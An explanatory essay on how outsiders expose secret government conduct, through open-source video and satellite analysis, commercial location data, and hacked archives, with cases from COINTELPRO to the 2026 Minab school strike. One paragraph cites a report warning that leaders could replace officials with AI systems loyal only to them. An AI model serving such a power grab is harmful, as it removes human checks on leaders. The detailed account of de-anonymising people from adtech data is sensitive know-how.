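# Exposing government wrongdoing without insiders: open-source investigation, commercial data and hacked archives

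## How government secrets come out, and when an insider is needed

Some government secrets conceal wrongdoing. A disclosure occurs when secret government conduct becomes public, by any route. Most people think first of leaks, which are disclosures that an insider makes on purpose and without permission. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a government's secrets, including contractors who maintain servers as well as ministers who sign orders. Daniel Ellsberg was an insider when he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. So was Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 gave reporters a mass of files on electronic surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

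People with no inside access also uncover government secrets. They study satellite images, buy records from companies, or break into computers and copy what they find. It is hard to establish whether they can do this without any help from insiders, because such help takes several forms and outsiders often cannot see it.

### Leaks as a check on governments

Some of the fullest evidence that exposure restrains officials comes from the Church Committee, which investigated US intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976. It found that agencies had ended many illegal or abusive domestic operations only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to, and it judged publicity "the most effective means of terminating or reforming those operations". The army, for instance, first tried to curb its collection of intelligence on citizens' politics in June 1970, after a magazine article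 described the programme and two congressional committees scheduled hearings. The CIA cut its secret ties to many student groups and private foundations after press reports prompted President Johnson to order a review.

Fear of exposure sometimes led officials to drop surveillance plans and programmes before they became public. President Nixon withdrew his approval of the Huston Plan, a scheme to loosen the rules on domestic spying, partly because he worried that it would get out. Officials ended several programmes for opening private mail when the intelligence looked too thin to justify the "flap potential", their jargon for the risk of disclosure. But that risk did not always deter them. When a Senate inquiry came near the CIA's own mail-opening in the 1960s, the agency considered suspending it, but carried on after the chief postal inspector said the inquiry would "soon cool off". Some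 abuses also ended without publicity or the fear of it. The CIA froze its drug tests on unwitting people after its inspector general questioned their morality. The committee regarded such cases as less common.

Its finding concerns exposure, and leaks are only one way to expose a programme. If a newspaper report brings a programme to an end, it does so whether the facts came from an insider or a burglar. So if leaks became scarce, other means of exposure could in principle have the same effect.

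Leaks are common even though they are usually illegal. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, David Pozen (2013) argued that the American government condones many of them because it benefits. The Federation of American Scientists summarized his article in *Leaks*, describing leaks as a safety valve and a covert messaging system, and noting that the officials who could enforce the law share an interest in a permissive culture. Rahul Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that this overstates how far the government chooses to allow leaks. He argued that political pressure from the American public, along with legal and technological limits that observers easily underestimate, keeps the executive from stopping them.

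The disagreement matters if governments come to employ fewer people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies advanced AI, warns that leaders could replace officials with AI systems loyal only to them, which would leave fewer people who might leak. If Sagar is right, governments would then have the means of stopping leaks that they have so far lacked. They would also lose something they use if Pozen is right, and might keep some human officials for that reason. That offers limited comfort, since the leaks leaders find useful rarely expose the leaders themselves.

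### Three routes from outside

Observation is the simplest of the outside routes. Government conduct leaves physical or digital traces that an outsider might find, such as a new wall in the desert or a convoy in the background of a holiday video. Open-source investigation means finding and checking facts using material that anyone may lawfully see or buy. Its best-known practitioners work at Bellingcat, an investigative group that the British blogger Eliot Higgins founded in 2014. They became known for using social media posts, satellite pictures and public records, and for publishing the steps behind their findings.

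Commercial data are records that companies collect and sell, such as phone locations and the tracks of ships and aircraft. The category overlaps with observation, since companies also sell satellite pictures, and an investigator who lawfully buys a flight record is still doing open-source work. The practical difference is that a phone company or an advertiser logged a movement for its own purposes, and an investigator later found another use for the log.

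A hacked archive is a set of files that someone outside an organisation has copied from its computers without permission. Some of these outsiders are hacktivists, who break into computer systems for a political purpose. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a non-profit founded in 2018, collects files that others have hacked or leaked and passes them to journalists, researchers and often the general public. A hack becomes a disclosure only when the public learns something from it about what a government did. In 2015 the US government acknowledged that intruders had taken personnel records on some 22 million employees and family members from its Office of Personnel Management, but the intruders never published the records.

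The law professor Peter Swire opens *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (Just Security, 2015) with that breach. He argues that intelligence secrets that once lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. Some of his reasons concern staff. Contractors who move from job to job feel less loyalty than the lifelong employees of the Cold War, and technologists tend to distrust secrecy. His other reasons concern what outsiders can discover. Amateur astronomers around the world track spy satellites from the ground, and outsiders worked out the CIA's secret prisoner flights by combining small clues. Swire had no need to separate the two groups of reasons in 2015, since both made secrets come out sooner. The difference would matter in a government with few human employees, because it would have few insiders who might leak its secrets, but outsiders such as the astronomers could still uncover them.

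### What "needs no insider" means

Insiders contribute to nearly every disclosure in one trivial sense: they did the secret thing, and often they wrote it down. A police report that a hacker copies exists because a police officer typed it. That cannot be what the phrase is about, or no disclosure would ever qualify. What matters is whether anyone with access did something beyond the job that helped the secret out. There are five possibilities, from the smallest contribution to the largest:

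1. Nothing. Everyone with access kept the rules, and outsiders found out anyway.
2. A careless mistake. Someone exposed a secret without meaning to.
3. Records sold for money. Someone with access sold data, perhaps with no idea what the buyer wanted them for.
4. Help to an intruder. Someone knowingly gave an outsider a password, a key or a plan of the system.
5. A deliberate leak. Someone chose the material and handed it over in order to disclose it.

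A disclosure therefore counts as needing no insider if it would still have happened had everyone with authorised access followed every rule. The astronomers' work meets this standard because an agency, however disciplined, cannot hide a satellite from someone with a telescope. The other four possibilities do not, because each depends on at least one person who made a mistake, sold information, helped or talked.

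Mistakes are the easiest category to overlook. The technologist Chris Soghoian, whose work Swire cites, showed that contractors looking for their next job had listed the names of classified programmes on their LinkedIn profiles. An investigator who searches those profiles uses only open sources and breaks no law, but depends entirely on an insider's indiscretion. A much larger exposure came in early 2019, when the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found a Chinese surveillance database open to anyone on the internet. An Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post described live location data on more than 2.5 million people in western China, with notes on the mosques, hotels and restaurants they had recently visited. EFF, an American digital-rights group, took the exposure as proof that the surveillance was real and as a reason to doubt the competence of the people running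 it. Gevers had no inside source, but he could find the data only because somebody had left the database unsecured.

So each of the three outside routes can fall at more than one of the five levels. Observation may need nothing from inside, or it may need a soldier to post a photograph he should have kept private. Commercial data may be bought lawfully, but investigators of the Russian state have also used *probiv*, the illegal trade in records from state and company databases, which relies on bribed employees. A hack would count as needing no insider if it used a flaw that nobody inside knew about, but not if it began with a clerk's weak password.

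This standard is strict, and for some purposes it is more useful to ask whether the disclosure needed a *willing* insider. Disclosures that depended on an insider's mistake would then count as insider-free, while those that depended on sales, help or leaks would still count as needing an insider. This looser standard is better for questions about fear or loyalty, because a government that terrifies its staff into silence may still employ careless people, perhaps more of them. If the question is about a government with few staff left to make mistakes, the strict standard is more useful.

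### The burglary at Media, Pennsylvania

The best-known American disclosure by outsiders began with a burglary. On the night of 8 March 1971, antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in the town of Media and took more than 1,000 documents, as WHYY's *How to break into the FBI* recounts. The group, which called itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI, sent copies to a senator, a congressman and three newspapers. The *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* alerted the FBI. Only the *Washington Post* published the story, under the byline of Betty Medsger, a young reporter new to the capital. Interviewed in MuckRock's *Remembering the burglary that broke COINTELPRO* (2019), Medsger guesses that a more experienced Washington reporter would have thought it her job to suppress the story.

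The accounts of the burglary mention no willing insider. But before the break-in, one of the burglars, Bonnie Raines, looked around the office by posing as a student researching opportunities for women, according to the magazine Coffee or Die. Whoever let her in unknowingly helped the burglars. The burglary plainly needed no insider by the looser standard. Whether it needed one by the strict standard depends on whether admitting a visiting student broke the office's rules and whether the group could have managed without her visit, both of which are hard to establish now.

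The public eventually learned much more than the stolen files contained. They led to the exposure of COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret programme to disrupt and discredit political groups at home, but the name appeared only on a single routing slip, and at first nobody outside the bureau knew what it meant. According to Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, Carl Stern, who covered the Justice Department for NBC News, noticed it in March 1972 on one of the stolen documents in a Senate committee office. Stern requested the programme's founding papers under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. Officials refused several times, so he sued and won. He then requested and received the operational files. This stage needed no leaker either, because the law compelled officials to release the papers.

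Insiders did play a part later. Congress declined to investigate in April 1971 and changed its mind only in January 1975, weeks after Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times*, relying on government sources, reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. Medsger treats the burglary as one essential step among several, which seems right. Outsiders provided the lead, but following it took a court, a stronger records law that Congress passed in 1974, and eventually some officials who talked.

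The FBI shut COINTELPRO down on 27 April 1971, seven weeks after the burglary and almost a year before Stern saw the slip. The Church Committee attributed the decision to disclosures in the press. Little had been published by then, but Medsger's reading of the FBI's own 34,000-page investigation suggests that officials were reacting to what might come out next. When she quoted from one packet of files, J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director, and his senior officials realised that she must also hold the page with the name on it. Even then, an internal memorandum written on the day of the closure left room for similar action in exceptional cases, under "tight procedures to insure absolute secrecy". The committee accepted the benefits of exposure but declined to condone the "extralegal activities" behind some of it.

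The FBI never identified the burglars, and most of them came forward only in 2014, for a book by Medsger. For 43 years, the public's evidence that outsiders had done it was the break-in itself and an anonymous group's claim, which turned out to be true.

### The Urumqi police database

The source of another famous set of files has not yet come forward. In January 2021, The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) described a police database from Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, the region of western China where the state has interned large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The database held 52 gigabytes of data in close to 250 million rows, produced by a reporting tool that a private company, Landasoft, had built for the police. The Intercept called the files "leaked" in its headline, but in the article it stated only that it had "obtained" them.

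Later writers have not agreed on whether to call the database leaked or hacked. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023), which drew on a different part of the same data, describes it as leaked to The Intercept in 2019. The organisation also rounded some figures up so that the Chinese authorities could not identify the source. The rounding is weak evidence of an insider, because a hacker also has reasons to hide, and in either case exact figures might reveal which copy of the database got out, and when. Adrian Zenz, a researcher who has worked on many internal documents from Xinjiang, lists the source as anonymous in *The Xinjiang Police Files* (2022) and adds that it is "unclear if leaked or hacked".

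Even that leaves out some possibilities. A police officer or an engineer at Landasoft could have leaked the database, and either would count as an insider. Someone could have sold a copy or let an intruder in. Someone could also have left the data on an open server, which is plausible given what Gevers found in the same region that year. Or a hacker could have broken in through a flaw that involved no employee. The public evidence fits every level of the ranking, from no insider involvement to a deliberate leak.

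None of this is a reason to doubt the files. Human Rights Watch compared digital fingerprints in the database with lists that two other organisations had separately extracted from Xinjiang police apps, and they matched. The match helps with authentication, which means testing whether a file is what it is said to be. The files' provenance, meaning where they came from and who handled them, is still an open question.

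Uncertainty over whether the Urumqi police database was leaked or hacked matters little to a reader who wants to know what the police did, but it matters a good deal to anyone counting how much the world learns from insiders and how much from outsiders. Zenz lists eight publications of internal or semi-public documents from Xinjiang between 2019 and 2022. Two concern the same set of papers, so there are seven bodies of material. Three came from anonymous sources in Xinjiang, through intermediaries, and look like leaks. Another three have no known leaker: a report that a Chinese university had published itself, a cache that Zenz gathered without hacking from social media networks used by local governments, and the Xinjiang Police Files, which an anonymous individual hacked from outside. The seventh is the Urumqi database. Insiders account for four of the seven if it was leaked, but only three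 if it was hacked.

The tally makes the other six look more certain than they are. An "anonymous source in Xinjiang" is probably an insider, but the phrase does not establish that the person had authorised access to the material. Zenz calls the social media cache a "large leak", but his account of how he got it mentions nobody who set out to disclose anything. Counting by volume would be even less reliable, because one database of uncertain origin has 250 million rows and one of the apparent leaks consists of 11 documents.

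A longer list of cases would not make the errors cancel out. Journalists protect leakers by saying as little as possible about where files came from, whereas hacktivists often want the credit, so cases with a known origin are likely to include too many hacks. The habit of calling any secret file that surfaces a "leak" creates the opposite bias. Sources also sometimes have reason to lie: an employee can stage a break-in to draw suspicion away from the office, and an intruder can pose as a troubled employee. Nobody knows how often either happens, so nobody can say with confidence whether an existing count overstates hacks or insider leaks.

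## What satellites and public video can show

Companies sell satellite images and space agencies give them away, so investigators don't need a leaker to get them, and a sceptic can get the same image and repeat the analysis. Public video is nearly as open. The person who filmed it may be anonymous, but anyone can compare the street in the background with a map.

### How investigators place and date a video

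Investigators first save the video, because platforms delete violent footage and frightened people delete their own posts. They download the best copy they can find, note the account and the time, and compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so investigators can detect tampering after the download, but not before it. They also search for earlier copies, because old footage often comes back with a new caption. The file's metadata, such as when, where and on what device it was recorded, would help a good deal, but most social media platforms remove it when a user uploads a file.

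The next step is geolocation, which means working out where someone took a picture by matching what it shows to maps and other images. Shop signs, road markings and the shape of the hills narrow the search to a region. Investigators then look for a combination of fixed features, such as a minaret beside a bend in the road, that occurs in only one place on the satellite map. Lines of sight then give the position of the camera. If a chimney stands exactly behind a street lamp in the frame, the camera must have been on the straight line through both. A second pair of objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

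Shadows can help show when an image was taken. If an upright object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *L* on level ground, the sun's elevation *e* satisfies tan *e* = *h*/*L*, and the shadow points directly away from the sun. For a known place, astronomical tables convert the sun's elevation and direction into a time and date. In the Iranian town of Minab, for example, the sun was about 55 degrees high at midday on 28 February 2026, so a two-metre post cast a shadow of about 1.4 metres. But the sun follows almost the same path on two dates each year, one on either side of the solstice, so a shadow that fits 28 February in Minab also fits mid-October. Weather records or the leaves on the trees may show which date is right. Satellite images can also narrow the date. If a wall is intact in Monday's image and in pieces in Tuesday's, any video showing it intact was filmed before Tuesday's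 image.

When several people have filmed the same event, investigators can synchronise the recordings using a shared moment, such as the first gunshot, and then follow one person from camera to camera. Over long distances they have to correct for the speed of sound, about 340 metres a second. A phone a kilometre from an explosion records the bang roughly three seconds after the flash, and investigators can use that delay to calculate the distance to the blast. Several recordings are also harder to forge than one, because a forger would have to make the shadows and bystanders match from every angle.

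### What a satellite can distinguish

A satellite's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and an object has to fill several pixels in each direction before an analyst can tell what it is. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills about 15 by 6 pixels at a resolution of 30 centimetres. At 3 metres it fills less than 2 by 1, too few for an analyst to tell it from a shed. The table gives approximate figures for the American companies Planet and Vantor (formerly Maxar) and for the European Union's Sentinel satellites, whose images are free.

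| Satellites | Resolution | How often they can return | What an analyst can distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet, PlanetScope | 3 m | About once a day | Buildings, roads, large craters |
| Planet, SkySat | 50 cm | On request, up to several times a day | Cars from lorries, serious roof damage |
| Vantor, WorldView-3 and WorldView Legion | 30 cm | On request, up to 15 times a day in some places | Types of vehicle, holes in a roof; a person is a pixel or two |
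| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Every 5 days with two satellites | Fields, burnt ground, smoke, large buildings |
| Sentinel-1 (radar) | 5 by 20 m | Every 6 days with two satellites | Ships, floods, heavy damage across a district |

Planet's more than 200 satellites photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, calls this frequency unparalleled among commercial satellites. The daily pictures are good for noticing changes. But the satellites that take the sharpest pictures have to be pointed at a target somebody has chosen, so there may be no sharp picture of an unremarkable building from the day before it became important.

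Cloud blocks all optical satellites, but radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and in the dark because they send out their own microwave pulses, which pass through cloud, and record the echoes. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from successive points along a satellite's orbit to imitate a much larger antenna. A standing wall and the ground in front of it form a corner that reflects pulses strongly back towards the satellite, whereas rubble scatters them, so a lasting change in the echo suggests that a building has gone. Bellingcat used a tool based on Sentinel-1 data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf in 2026. The resolution of this data is too coarse to show a single hole in a roof, so such a map is mostly a guide to where to look more closely.

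Coarse satellite images are sometimes enough on their own. CJR describes how Reuters reporters used three kinds of Sentinel satellite to identify a suspected oil spill of dozens of square kilometres near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Coarse images can also help check sharper ones from a source with a motive to deceive. After American satellite companies began withholding images of the region in March 2026, *Washington Post* reporters used images Iran had published of its own strikes on American bases. They overlaid these on the latest sharp Planet images they could get and on newer, blurrier European ones, and the Iranian images appeared genuine. The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Ten of the structures did not appear in the Iranian images, but the reporters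 found them in older Planet images.

### The launcher that shot down flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over a part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later Russia's defence ministry presented radar and satellite material that it said showed a Ukrainian warplane near the airliner and Ukrainian Buk launchers in the area. A Buk launcher is a tracked vehicle that carries four anti-aircraft missiles. Russia has always denied that one of its own launchers crossed the border.

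Local people had photographed and filmed a Buk that day, usually on the back of a lorry. Bellingcat and other volunteers geolocated the pictures and found that they traced a route east from Donetsk through Zuhres and Torez to Snizhne, near where investigators later placed the launch. A video from the following morning showed a Buk with one of its four missiles missing. The Russian ministry said the video was filmed in a town under Ukrainian control, citing a billboard in the frame. Investigators matched the billboard, the road and the overhead wires to a junction in separatist-held Luhansk, on the way to Russia.

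To find out where the launcher had come from, Bellingcat looked at videos that Russians had posted in June 2014 of a military convoy travelling from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border. One launcher in the convoy had a partly illegible number and the same dents, worn paint and mix of wheel types as the one in Donetsk. The strength of such a match depends on how rare the combination is. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five such marks appears on one launcher in ten and that the marks are unrelated. Only one launcher in 100,000 would then have all five, and Russia owns far fewer launchers than that. Marks are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests if they tend to occur together because a single accident or paint shop produced them.

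Bellingcat concluded that the launcher belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. The Joint Investigation Team, a group of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands and four other countries, announced the same conclusion in May 2018. Most of the pictures came from passers-by, so getting them didn't require a source inside the Russian army. Bellingcat's later work identifying the brigade's members did depend on insiders' mistakes, because it used what soldiers and their relatives had posted on social media.

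In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence, two Russians and a Ukrainian, of murder and of causing the crash of Flight MH17, and acquitted a fourth. The judges found that a Buk missile fired from a farm field near the village of Pervomaiskyi had brought the aircraft down, and that Russia had overall control of the separatist forces at the time. They accepted the pictures of the launcher's journey, but no photograph connected the three men to it. That link came largely from phone calls that Ukraine's security service had intercepted, in which the men discussed getting a Buk and moving it. Even with the calls, witnesses and missile fragments, the court could not establish who was in the crew, who gave the order to fire or why. The judges said the crew may have mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft.

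### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran"; ProPublica noted that he offered no evidence. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the matter was under investigation.

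By then satellite images had already made Trump's account hard to believe. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined a low-resolution image from 2 March, which showed the damaged school and at least seven other impact sites inside the compound. A very high-resolution image from 4 March confirmed detonations at eight or more points, and at five of them the damage looked as if munitions had come through the roof before exploding. One stray Iranian missile could not have done that. Separate hits on separate buildings suggest guided weapons. NPR, the American public radio network, was the first news organisation to report this, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

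A day after Trump spoke, the Iranian news agency Mehr released a video, shot from a building site opposite the base, of a missile diving almost vertically into the compound. Bellingcat geolocated the video. John Gilbert, a weapons specialist, told TIME (2026) that the missile's black colour, cross-shaped wings and small tail fins matched known pictures of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The United States is the only country in the war that fires Tomahawks. Iran's state broadcaster also published photographs of what it called fragments of the missile that hit the school, but TIME could not verify them.

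However, the video shows a missile hitting the base, not the school, so investigators had to connect the two strikes through their timing and the pattern of damage. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images, social media posts and verified video to show that a precision strike had hit the school at about the same time as the attacks on the base. That made American responsibility very likely, though a second attacker was still possible.

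American officials soon removed most of the remaining doubt. On 11 March, two of them told The Intercept that the military had made a preliminary finding that the United States carried out the attack (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026).

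Outside investigators could make a good guess at the reason for the strike, but satellites could not show what warnings the military had received, and confirmation came from people with inside access. Amnesty International, which counted the school and 12 other structures hit by guided weapons, noted that the school building had once been part of the IRGC compound and said the Americans might have used old intelligence. Within two weeks, *New York Times* reporters had learned of a military intelligence database that still listed the school as part of the base, although a wall had separated the two a decade earlier, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that three sources later told CNN the military had ignored repeated warnings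 to re-check old intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", as YAC News reported in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. It found that two munitions had struck the school a short time apart, the second hitting the upper floor, where children had moved. This is strong evidence of where the missiles were aimed but much weaker evidence of what the people who chose the target believed, because someone can aim accurately at a school that a database describes as a barracks. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks,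 partly because it had not done everything feasible to check the target. American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information, and the State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

#### The death toll

Reports of the number killed range from about 150 to 182. Two careful, separate counts nearly agree. The prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, and Crust News gives his breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian deaths in war, identified 157 victims, 123 of them children, according to The Independent. The UN's numbers are consistent with the prosecutor's count. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives a combined toll of at least 178 civilians for Minab and a second strike. The second strike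 killed 22, which leaves at least 156 for Minab.

The higher numbers are mostly early ones. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165 and The Intercept at least 175. The figure of 168 comes from Iranian state media. The Associated Press reports it as the total, but a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT gives 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. Somebody probably mistook the total for the number of children. The best estimate is 156 or 157. The remaining difference may depend on whether each count includes the unborn child and how it treats children who were not pupils.

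#### The American inquiry

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so what the public knows of the official explanation comes from leaks. Investigators submitted the findings to Central Command in April, according to an official in the report that KEYT carried, who attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. According to Crust News' summary of that story, the report had been nearly finished for months and cites flawed intelligence, outdated images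 and too much reliance on AI as causes.

### The shooting of Alex Pretti

Federal agents shot Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse, on a Minneapolis street on 24 January 2026, during a large immigration operation. Within hours, the Department of Homeland Security said that he had approached Border Patrol officers with a 9-millimetre handgun and violently resisted when they tried to disarm him. Senior officials suggested that he had come to massacre law officers.

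Several bystanders had filmed the shooting from different positions. Bellingcat and a number of newsrooms synchronised the videos and examined them frame by frame. Pretti was holding a phone and filming. He stepped in after an agent pushed a woman. An agent pepper-sprayed him, and a group of agents wrestled him to the ground. One agent then reached into the struggle with empty hands and came out holding a gun that looked like the one the department had identified as Pretti's in a photograph it released. The first shot followed almost at once. The agents fired about ten shots in roughly five seconds, some after he had collapsed.

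Some of these findings are more certain than others. Video from more than one angle clearly shows the phone, and nobody has pointed to a frame in which Pretti holds a gun. The evidence that an agent had taken the gun before the first shot comes from a few frames in which bodies block part of the view, though more than one camera supports it. No bystander's video could settle whether the man who fired first knew that his colleague had the gun. An official notice to Congress a few days later stated that an agent had shouted that Pretti had a gun and that two agents had then fired. It did not repeat the claim that Pretti had threatened anyone with it.

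Discrediting the government's first account took about a day and required no insider. But the agents wore masks, and reporters used government records to identify the two who had fired.

### What the pictures leave out

An order to fire and the reasons for it leave no mark on the ground. Most of what happens indoors is also hidden. Satellite images can show the walls and watchtowers of a camp in Xinjiang, but not why the state is holding a particular person there. Even whose weapon was used can remain in dispute. The UN mission also attributed to the United States a strike on the Iranian city of Lamerd on the same day as Minab, in which missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes. US Central Command denies carrying out the strike.

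Investigators' need for images also biases what they look at. In Minneapolis, many people had phones and the internet worked. Iran imposed a near-total communications blackout after an uprising began there in December 2025. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission that examined Minab found that Iranian security forces had killed protesters in every province, including at least 221 children. That is more children than died in the school. But those killings were spread across a country under blackout, and the mission acknowledged that the blackout had hampered its work. Frame-by-frame reconstruction suits a single event filmed by several cameras, and a government can ensure that there are few such events.

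Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, told CJR that investigators increasingly need expensive commercial images to tell a story of harm and have powerful people believe it. If she is right, even truthful witnesses are at a disadvantage when nobody has paid for images of their village.

Among the sources used here, only Pitman and Walsh (2025), in *Policy considerations of open-source intelligence*, tried to study investigators' habits systematically. They compiled a dataset of Bellingcat's investigations and recorded the year, subject and main source of information for each, and whether it mentioned pictures or video. Zhao (2025), in *Article Review 2*, a student's review of the study, gives the period as 2014 to 2024 and summarises the main findings. Bellingcat uses pictures and video to make its conclusions more credible, which can reveal personal information about people the police are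 not looking for. When someone in a photograph had no part in a crime, Bellingcat's researchers stress this, but the study found that such people can still face hostility. The consequences of open-source work more generally ranged from the exposure of civilians' data to effects on military operations.

The finding about credibility fits the worry that well-filmed events get more attention, but the study cannot confirm that worry because its dataset contains only investigations that Bellingcat carried out. Measuring what investigators neglect would require a list of events they could have investigated but did not, and the available lists include only abuses that somebody has already found.

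## Records that companies and brokers sell

Business records sometimes identify the people who planned a strike or a shooting, which pictures of the event rarely do, because officers on a secret mission still have to travel, make phone calls and park their cars. A phone company has to know which mast a phone is near to connect a call, and it logs the time, the mast and the other number. This information is called metadata, which is data about the call that doesn't include the conversation. Airlines keep passenger lists, and apps may send a phone's position to advertisers.

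An intelligence service can issue false passports and spare phones, but an invented person with no tax number, car or registered home looks odd to anyone who checks. So does a real officer whose records have been deleted. Christo Grozev, who led Bellingcat's research on Russia, said in Meduza's *It's always a choice* (2020) that Russian military intelligence had begun restoring its officers' passport entries after realising that blank ones aroused suspicion.

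### Records that anyone can get

Most aircraft transmit their identity and position by radio every second or so, to help controllers and other pilots avoid collisions. Hobbyists pick up the signals with cheap receivers and pool the data on public websites. Large ships transmit similar signals. Flight records helped outsiders trace the CIA's secret prisoner flights, but tracking an aircraft or ship doesn't show who was aboard. Crews can also turn the transmitter off or send a false position.

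Fitness app data can expose individuals. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that a world map of exercise routes from the app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, where few other people used the app. That map combined many users' runs, but if a soldier's own profile is public, anyone can trace the soldier from the base to a home address.

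Advertising data cover far more people. Google and Apple give each phone an advertising ID, a string of characters that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. Developers earn money by building a tracking company's code into an app or by auctioning advertising space. In an auction, the app sends details about the user, sometimes including an exact location, to dozens or hundreds of possible bidders. Some of these companies keep the details and sell them on. A broker ends up with a long table in which each row contains an advertising ID, a location and a time.

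In 2024 reporters from Netzpolitik, a German news site, and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained such a table from a broker in Florida. It held 3.6 billion locations in Germany, recorded over about two months at the end of 2023 and linked to about 11 million advertising IDs. Each ID had an average of five or six locations a day. The table was a free sample, meant to attract subscribers to a live feed that cost around $14,000 a month.

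The table contained no names, but the reporters could work some out. They grouped the rows by ID and looked for clusters. A phone usually spends the night at its owner's home and the working day at the office, and if the home is a detached house, the owner's name may be on the doorbell or in the phone book. The reporters identified a senior official who dealt with security at a federal ministry and an employee of a German intelligence service. In November 2024, working with the American magazine WIRED, they followed phones from US and NATO bases in Germany to private homes, supermarkets and sometimes brothels, according to heise online's *Media research*.

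A year later the two newsrooms and partners in Belgium, France and the Netherlands analysed 278 million locations recorded in Belgium over a few weeks in 2024 and 2025. Netzpolitik's summary, *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*, reports about 9,600 locations from 543 devices at NATO headquarters, 5,800 from 756 devices in the European Parliament and 2,000 from 264 devices at the headquarters of the European Commission. The reporters worked out the home addresses of five current or former EU employees, three of them in senior posts.

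The main article, *Targeting the EU*, reports that two of the five confirmed the data were right. A digital-rights campaigner also volunteered her advertising ID, and the reporters found it in the sample with only one location, so the data are real but patchy. Device counts are less trustworthy than individual tracks, because brokers sometimes attach invented IDs to real locations to make a dataset look bigger. A phone at NATO headquarters may also belong to a visitor or a caterer rather than to NATO staff.

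The legality of selling these data in Europe is disputed. Brokers say that users consented, but Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, considers the trade illegal. European law requires informed consent, and someone who installs a weather app cannot know which companies will end up with the data. Still, the reporters got their samples openly, without a bribe or a break-in. They did not always depend on anyone's carelessness either. The Belgian military told them that it often bans private phones, but not in living quarters, so a soldier whose phone was tracked there had not necessarily broken any rule. Advertising data can therefore meet the strict standard for a disclosure that needs no insider.

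So far, these investigations have exposed the data trade and the vulnerability of officials, but no secret wrongdoing by the officials themselves. The Intercept (2022) described a sales presentation in which Anomaly Six, an American company, tracked Russian troops along the Ukrainian border, Chinese submarines and American intelligence staff. A reporter who already suspected a particular building could use such data to look for the phones that visited it. But governments can buy the same data and use it to find out whom a reporter met. At least two German state police offices have bought such data, according to heise online's *Advertising tracking*, and CPJ, a group that defends press freedom, warns that it helps governments watch journalists.

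### The Russian market in stolen records

*Probiv*, the illegal trade in state and company records, takes its name from Russian slang for "punching through". The Moscow Times (2021) traces the trade to people who abuse the access their jobs give them. Most are junior. Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) mentions low-level employees of banks, phone companies and police departments. Shop assistants at phone companies often supply call records, according to Meduza's *Too much is slipping through* (2025), a translation of an investigation by the Russian outlet Verstka. A senior police investigator in Omsk looked up seven people as a favour to a retired colleague, not for money.

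Many searches don't require a new bribe, because copies of whole databases, such as Moscow's vehicle register, have circulated for years. Bots on the messaging app Telegram can search them in minutes. For about 10 euros, one bot gave Bellingcat the passport number, car, traffic violations and usual parking places of Anatoliy Chepiga. Bellingcat had already identified Chepiga, an officer, as one of the people who poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018.

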